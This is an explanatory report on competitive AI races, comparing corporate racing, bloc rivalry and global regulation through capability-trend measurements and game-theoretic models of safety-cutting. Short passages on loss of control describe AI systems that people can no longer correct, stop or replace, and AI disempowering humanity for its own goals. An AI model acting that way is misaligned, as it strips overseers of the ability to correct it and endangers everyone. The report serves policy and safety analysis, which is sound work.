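# International coordination and racing: how the structure of competition sets the pace of AI development

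## What an AI race is, and three ways competition can be arranged

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do. The frontier consists of the most capable systems at a given time and the developers who build them. A race differs from ordinary commercial competition in how much the competitors think they could win. Some believe that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability could dominate everyone else, so they see coming second as losing altogether. This puts pressure on developers to avoid delays, since spending three months testing a model gives rivals three months to catch up.

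Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity. On average, the experts put the chance that such competition would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 at 16.6% if organisations carried on as before, and below 10% with pragmatic countermeasures. These figures are averaged opinions rather than measured frequencies, and "catastrophe" meant either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which are very different events.

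The strength of competitive pressure depends on who controls the pace of development. In corporate racing, companies compete with no binding limit on their pace. In bloc rivalry, states or alliances compete, and each can control its own developers but not the other side's. Under global regulation, one set of rules binds every leading developer in every leading country.

### Pace and how researchers measure it

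Pace is the rise in frontier capability per unit of calendar time. Nobody can measure capability directly, so researchers use stand-ins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a score of 150. These values are arbitrary, so only differences between scores and rates of change are meaningful. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found a linear rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that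 rate, a gain of 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, takes about 17 months.

The other common stand-in is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult the task is, not how long the AI takes, which is usually several times less than the person. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's values: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours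 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The two measures roughly agree. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio still holds, 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months.

Both measures are less reliable for the most capable models. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and few harder ones remained to show its upper limit. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained, a program can score them, and they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's index shares the faults of its benchmarks.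 Developers can tune models to do well on them, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models (which anyone can download) do so more aggressively. If they do, followers are further behind the leaders than their scores suggest.

Both measures are also limited because they depend mostly on models that outsiders can test. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week review of Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true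 figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

That seems at odds with Epoch AI's straight line. One company's progress need not match the industry's best score, but the unreleased models probably explain a good part of the gap. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could mean that Anthropic's rate never changed and one model jumped ahead, but he argues that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. If he is right, public charts show a change of pace only some months after it happens.

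METR's finding also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot verify much of the conclusion.

### Why pace bears on control

Some safety work takes a minimum amount of time, however good the tools are. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its task suite on a single model, and its page lists three recent models that it had not yet measured. Institutions take even longer. If AI progress doubles in speed, a law that takes two years to pass has to cope with what would have been four years of progress at the old pace. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said in a statement included in ETV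 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks grow. The case for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains, is that it would let safety research and institutions keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress in September 2026, while METR's review was under way.

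AI development may also speed itself up, because AI systems help engineers build the next generation of AI, which then helps more. Infobae reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty about the figure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build a model) had not caused the acceleration. People still ran the research and used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff guessed that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since a faster individual does not make a whole company faster by the same factor. Anthropic has nonetheless declared that it meets the AI-research threshold in its own safety policy. It based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones, according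 to the stock-market filing that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

This loop could matter most during the takeoff period. That period starts with AI that fully automates software engineering, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the Automated Coder. It ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the research in between would take people ten years at their present speed, and AI makes it ten times faster on average, the takeoff period lasts one year. Every test, law and negotiation that belongs to that stage then has to fit into that year. The next stage is superintelligence, AI substantially more capable than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

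The fear is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems they have built. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term more strongly, for AI that disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals, which they regard as the default result of building superintelligence soon. The first definition leaves open what happens after people lose control. Speed matters because people can correct a mistake only while they still have the means to.

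Experts disagree about both halves of this story. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of respondents thought there was at least a 50% chance that, once AI outperforms people at most tasks, technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. That objection is stronger against a sudden economic boom than against a sudden improvement in software inside a laboratory. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the feedback loop itself, in a paper that Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest on the sceptical side. Experts disagree even more about the outcome. Barnett and Scher think extinction is likely on the present course, whereas Saeri and colleagues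 note that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

### Who decides, who bears the risk, who can defect

Under corporate racing, each company chooses its own speed. Its owners and staff collect most of the gains from being early, while a serious accident would mostly harm people with no say in the decision. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed also judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible. Defection hardly arises, because there is no binding rule to break. A company may promise to slow down and then change its mind, and keeping the promise puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals do not make the same one.

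Bloc rivalry moves the decision to governments. A government can stop its own companies from undercutting one another, which removes one source of haste, but it cannot control the other bloc and may push its developers harder than the market would. The risk now extends to citizens of the rival bloc and of countries that build no frontier AI, and it includes war as well as accidents. Either bloc can break an informal agreement by running a secret project.

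Under global regulation, the participating states jointly limit the pace of AI development and apply that limit at home. Everyone waits longer for the benefits and shares whatever risk remains. A company can still cheat, but the most important kind of defection is a breakout, in which one party breaches the agreement by advancing secretly or openly. The states therefore need a way to detect a breakout and respond before the advantage becomes decisive.

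Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has shifted from technical research towards policy, divide the possibilities into four scenarios. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little government intervention. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. In Threat of Sabotage, progress is slow because states threaten to wreck each other's projects. In their preferred scenario, Off Switch and Halt, states first build the legal and technical means to stop frontier development everywhere, and later use them. Their risk ratings, which are their own judgements, correspond to the three arrangements as follows.

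| Scenario | Nearest arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Corporate racing | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | Bloc rivalry | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Bloc rivalry | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Global regulation | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

"Lock-in" here means the world getting stuck with bad values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. Two of the scenarios fall under bloc rivalry, but they differ sharply in speed, so rivalry between states does not by itself imply a fast pace. The slow version is fragile because it needs projects that are secure enough to keep terrorists out but exposed enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. A halt is the strictest form of global regulation, but regulation could also allow development at a reduced speed.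 The low ratings in the last row seem to describe a halt that works; Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one as a separate drawback, and they acknowledge that it might have to last for decades.

They also doubt that Light-Touch can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance. If so, corporate racing will give way to one of the other arrangements.

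### When trust can help

Whether rivals could agree to slow down depends partly on what each would gain by cheating. Game theory represents this with payoffs, numbers that rank how good each outcome is for each player. In the table, developers A and B each choose to race or to hold back. The numbers are invented, and the first in each pair is A's payoff.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
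|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to race. If the rival holds back, a player gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the player gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both players therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

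The stag hunt is named after hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together, but are each tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. In the table, only the payoff for racing alone changes, to 2. Both racing is still an equilibrium, since neither player wants to be the only one holding back. But both holding back is now an equilibrium too, since neither player has a reason to start racing if the other is holding back.

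Trust can be represented by *p*, A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* exceeds one half, so inspections, open communication or a good record can change A's decision by raising *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is still worth 3*p*, but racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is one point more at every value of *p*. A does better by racing even when certain that B will hold back, so only a change in the payoffs helps, such as a penalty of more than one point for racing. Repeated play can sometimes supply that penalty, because a player can punish a breach in a later round. But if the winner of a race might gain a permanent advantage, the players can't count on having a later round in which to punish a breach.

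Which game the racers are in depends on how much they think winning is worth, which depends in turn on how likely they think they are to lose control of their AI, a disputed question. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if the winner keeps control of its AI and nothing if it does not. If the chance of losing control is 50%, racing alone has an expected value of 2, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the game changes once the chance of losing control exceeds 25%.

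Both sides have to see it that way. If B thinks the danger is negligible, B still faces the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and will race. A takes the danger seriously but can predict that B will race, so A does better to race too. In this model, an agreement that relies on trust alone cannot hold unless both sides share an understanding of the risks. How to create that understanding is one of the research questions Barnett and Scher set out for an off switch.

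## Why competitors cut safety to gain speed

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt give each developer only two options, to race or to hold back. Real developers have many options, such as testing a system for a week or for six months, and some developers are more skilled than others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race with both features.

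### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

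Enmity, written *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. A team values that outcome at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the most capable team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without making a challenge worthwhile, so:

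winner's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

For example, if the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. The runner-up chooses 0.3, so the leader wins but would lose if it were any more careful. If enmity is 1, the leader still wins with the same lead, but it can choose a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%.

The overall risk is averaged over all possible leads. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and there are *n* teams, the average gap between the top two is 1/(*n* + 1). With an enmity of 1, the winner's safety equals its lead, so the average risk is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. With an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is twice its lead, and any lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety. For two teams, a lead of Δ has probability density 2(1 − Δ), so the risk is the integral of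 (1 − 2Δ) × 2(1 − Δ) from 0 to 0.5, or about 0.42.

These figures assume that adding one unit of safety means giving up exactly one unit of capability, and nobody has measured either quantity on such a scale, so they are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk.

### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. In the second case, all teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to that team, so the cut gains it ε*se*/µ. The cut also adds ε/*n* to its expected loss from disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), and all teams choose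 this level unless it exceeds 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from the paper's formulas.

| Teams, enmity and range of capability | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
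| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

When µ, the weight of capability, is 10, a team that abandons all precautions gains only a tenth of the distance between the weakest possible team and the strongest, so cutting safety rarely changes the winner. Risk falls as µ rises, whatever the teams know. When µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gives little advantage, though they think the technology mostly determines µ.

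In this model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, a result the paper calls surprising. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other conditions. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. If everyone's capability is public, the winner takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close, however strong they both are.

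In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the top two teams are likely to be closer together when there are more teams, which increases the danger if capabilities are public. But the winner is also less likely to be weak, so extra teams can reduce the danger if capabilities are private and capability matters a lot. In most cases, fewer teams and less enmity make the race safer, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, joint projects and shared discoveries. They also consider encouraging secrecy where enmity is high or capability matters a lot, but note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

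Frontier AI doesn't exactly fit any of the three cases. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons make much of the ranking public, but part of it stays private because some models are unreleased.

### When the front-runner can still lose

The highest score always wins in Armstrong's model, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Research is usually less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a better score brings victory. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% if *m* is 10. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning, and as *m* grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's.

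States have less reason to cut safety when luck decides much of the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that risk rises as luck matters less when capabilities are private or unknown. For public capabilities, they proved only that a race in which luck plays no part is riskier than one decided by luck, though in their simulations risk also rose over most of the range between the two.

Luck also changes the effect of information. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, in which case both can be careful, or close, in which case both cut safety to win. The second effect outweighs the first only in decisive races. In one worked example with an enmity of 0.9, public information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development,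 when progress is uncertain, and can do harm late in the race.

They illustrate this with the Cold War. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, when the United States was close behind, and the Americans hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. The Soviet leadership also boasted of a long-range missile arsenal it didn't have. The US Air Force believed the country was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. These cases show how the reasoning could work in practice, but they don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit. The missile case is also partly a contest to stockpile an existing weapon, whereas the model describes a race to build a new one first.

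Competitors' beliefs about the race can matter as much as the facts. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can have a similar effect, because people who think a small advantage will decide the race have more reason to cut safety.

A larger lead does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind waits to deploy the technology until it has caught up. But when hostility is high, a wider gap increases the danger, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the research. This matters for proposals to make AI safer by giving one country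 a commanding lead, because the country left behind also decides what risks to take.

### Races that last many rounds

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied a race that developers run in rounds. Developers earn a small income each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that plays safe pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* it loses everything it has earned.

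Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have done well for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. Players also occasionally make mistakes or experiment. In the model, a player can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's previous move.

In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the income from the rounds. Two safe developers split the prize equally, and so do two unsafe ones, but the unsafe pair finishes *s* times as fast and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Per unit of time, mutual safety is therefore better for the developers if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, which is one of two thresholds that determine the result.

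The second threshold determines which strategy tends to spread. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, for a total of one and a half prizes. A safe player wins half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of half a prize. After adjusting for speed (*s*) and risk (*p*), safety tends to spread only if 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

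If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, developers choose safety without being forced to when the chance of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off developing safely, but unsafe development spreads anyway, so regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that speed benefits the developers and that regulation makes them worse off. When more than two teams compete, the range in which regulation helps expands and the range in which developers choose safety on their own disappears, because a single unsafe team is enough to win the race.

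In long races, by contrast, the income from each round matters more than a distant prize, and safe strategies usually spread by themselves. Monitoring is also more effective, because an unsafe developer that is caught loses that round's income. If the risk is low, developers may even lose out by being too cautious, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to go faster. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) later argued in an article for a general audience that one rule for all AI races would work badly, and that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate.

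The finding that regulation can do harm depends on whose losses count. In this model, welfare is the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues checked that their short-race results hold when a setback also hurts other racers, but the model leaves out people outside the race. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and has a 20% chance of a setback, each developer's expected rate of return is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times the safe rate, so speed is the better choice in the model. A disaster that also killed bystanders could easily reverse that result. The finding therefore applies more to failed products than to loss of control over AI.

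### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a version of this race into an online game. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, who came from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing against one rival. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

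The winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 45% chance of losing everything.

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, and the standardised difference between the groups was only 0.03. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely with the higher maximum. A separate gambling task, meant to measure appetite for risk, did not predict participants' choices.

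In the 10% group, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other groups (about a third of a standard deviation). But the researchers added this group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. It was about 69% South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so the difference may partly reflect who took part. The difference was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

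The finding in the title, that participants who fell behind chose Unsafe more often, comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their predictions had failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) by about 34%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and when the researchers excluded first-round choices, it shrank to 27% and was no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

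The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, even this estimate fell to 1.3 times and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so part of the pattern may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

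The experiment gives some evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them take risks. It can't show that competition made people less safe, because every participant had a rival. Its most useful result may be the failure of a prediction. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated that, of four simple strategies, the only equilibrium in the 90% group was to start safe and then copy the rival. Two players who did this would never choose Unsafe, yet participants chose it more than half the time. With a few pounds at stake, they may have been confused or bored, but the result is a reason to doubt predictions that assume people calculate perfectly.

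### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their safety levels once and cannot react to one another. They treat this as a simplification of a longer process, in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others until none wants to go further. Repeated play can also encourage cooperation, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But in the short races that Han and colleagues modelled, conditionally safe players made no difference to the thresholds, because the final prize outweighs anything a rival can withhold along the way. In long races, the threat of retaliation restrains unsafe play. A one-shot model is therefore a reasonable approximation when competitors think a decisive prize is close, but a poor one for an ordinary, long-lasting market. It also doesn't let developers slow down as the danger grows, which they can do in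 models where they choose their speed over time.

Another simplification is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, when in practice several companies run powerful systems at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions and found that the risk rose, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and so invests less in safety. If enmity is 1 and neither state knows its capability, making both equally responsible for overall safety can halve the level of safety each chooses. But a market with several survivors may have lower enmity, because a company that comes second can still sell its products. Having more than one winner could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much second place is worth.

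Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that every gain in safety slows a team down. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. For example, a company can't sell a coding agent that deletes its customers' files. A small change to Armstrong's model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the first half of the safety scale doesn't slow teams down, so every team adopts it. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities between 0 and 1, the winner's safety becomes its lead plus 0.5, up to a maximum of 1, and the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 21%.

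The remaining 21% comes from precautions that do slow development. Customers notice everyday failures, so companies have a commercial reason to fix them. Companies have less reason to spend months checking for a rare failure that no customer has seen and that would mostly harm other people, so these are the checks that competition may lead them to cut.

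## How rivalry between companies sets the pace

A company decides how fast to develop AI as well as how many precautions to take. Two forces push it to go faster than the industry as a whole would choose. One is that finishing first wins profits that would otherwise go to a rival. The other is that if the company's haste causes a catastrophe, it counts its own losses but not those of its competitors or anyone else. Economists studied the first force, in research on patents, long before they studied the second.

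### Patent races

In a patent race, only the first firm to finish an invention profits from it. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled *n* identical firms that each invest once. The investment sets the firm's rate, *h*, its chance of finishing per unit of time. The firms' rates add up, so the expected wait for the invention is 1/(*nh*). When another firm enters, each firm invests less, but the invention still arrives sooner. In a hypothetical example, a lone firm invests enough to finish in 10 years on average. If a second firm enters and each cuts back until it would need 12 years alone, the first of them will finish after 6 years on average.

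Firms in Loury's model also invest more than would maximise their joint profits, because part of each firm's return is a better chance of winning at the others' expense, which doesn't benefit the industry as a whole.

Later models let firms adjust their effort during the race. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race. If these models are right, a race moves faster when the competitors are close.

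Laboratory experiments give this mixed support. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players invested most when tied, less when leading and least when behind. But in an earlier test of Harris and Vickers's theory, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not have the predicted effect. Low investment by followers is compatible with the weak evidence from Fernández Domingos and Han that players who fall behind take more risks, because effort costs money in a patent race, whereas the unsafe choice in their game was both faster and better paid.

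In the classic models of rivals who watch each other's progress, the worst effect of haste is wasted money. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that these models include no shared danger. In their own model, each firm's research adds to the chance of a disaster that hits both firms.

### A model of the takeoff period

In the single-author working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each force speeds up a race with a shared danger. The paper's numbers describe an illustrative scenario.

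The race covers the takeoff period. Capability, *F*, is 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 when AI outperforms top human experts. Each company's compute, *K*, doubles every six months whatever the company does. The company divides it between serving customers, safety research and capability research, and keeps the same division throughout. Safety research gets 5%. The company chooses only *x*, the share for capability research, and customers get the rest. Capability then rises at the rate

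d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where φ (phi) is the productivity of research, which grows tenfold over the period because better AI helps with the work. The square root represents diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the speed.

Gan sets the length of the takeoff period, *T*, at 18 months when companies put 50% of their compute into capability research. For any other share, the equation gives

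2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If a company halves its research share to 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the final bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 3.586. That equals 2 to the power of 1.842, which makes *T* 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months. This delays arrival by only about four months. Because of diminishing returns, half the compute still produces 71% as much research. If compute stayed constant, that would stretch 18 months to 25.5. But compute keeps growing, so a slower company has more of it by the time it reaches each stage, which shortens the delay by more than three months.

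Safety knowledge, *S*, grows by 0.086 a month, however fast capability rises. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*(*F*), is the danger of having a system of capability *F* in use, and it builds up every month. (This *h* is unrelated to Loury's.) The second is the danger of training stronger systems whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of learning cuts them to about 36% of what they would otherwise be.

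Slowing down reduces the danger of training stronger systems only by letting more safety knowledge accumulate before each gain in capability, because the total capability to be gained is the same at any speed. It also means people live longer with dangerous systems that are already in use. In Gan's calibration, if safety knowledge did not grow at all, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow development. The results that follow therefore depend on the assumption that an extra year would teach researchers a lot about safety.

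### What a racing company counts

Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the fall in cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period) when slower research delays arrival by one month. At the racing speed, an extra month of learning lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108 and the longer exposure raises it by 0.026, so the net benefit is about 0.083. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, so if every company took one more month, the chance would fall to about 73%.

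Each company has a business that it keeps whether or not it wins the race, and a chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe destroys both for every company. A company's chance of winning depends on the companies' arrival dates, according to an S-shaped formula like the one Emery-Xu and colleagues used. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) is 0.075. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

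Suppose that one of *N* companies speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. It gains *r*, the monthly discount rate, because it gets its profits sooner. It also gains κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from better odds, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Its loss is *V*/*N*, because its own research accounts for one *N*th of the industry's hazard. The company stops speeding up when the gain equals the loss, and multiplying both sides by *N* gives

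*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

A common rule binds all the companies to the same research share, so none improves its odds by going faster. The rule also reflects what they all stand to lose. Under this rule, the companies' joint profits are highest when *V* = *r*.

With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half the industry's value, the racing formula comes to about 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality (the risk that each company imposes on the others and ignores) for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5. A racing company therefore waits an extra month only if that lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while companies under a common rule would do so for a reduction of 0.0025.

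### Eighteen months against 69

The table shows the results when Gan removes each force. The takeoff period in the second row comes from putting the research share into the arrival formula.

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, hazard externality removed | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
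| Three companies, contest removed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule (both removed) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first row is an input, because Gan chose the 18 months, the 75% and the 50% share and then adjusted κ until racing companies would choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race this fast, and how much slower they would go without it, but it can't show that they will race this fast.

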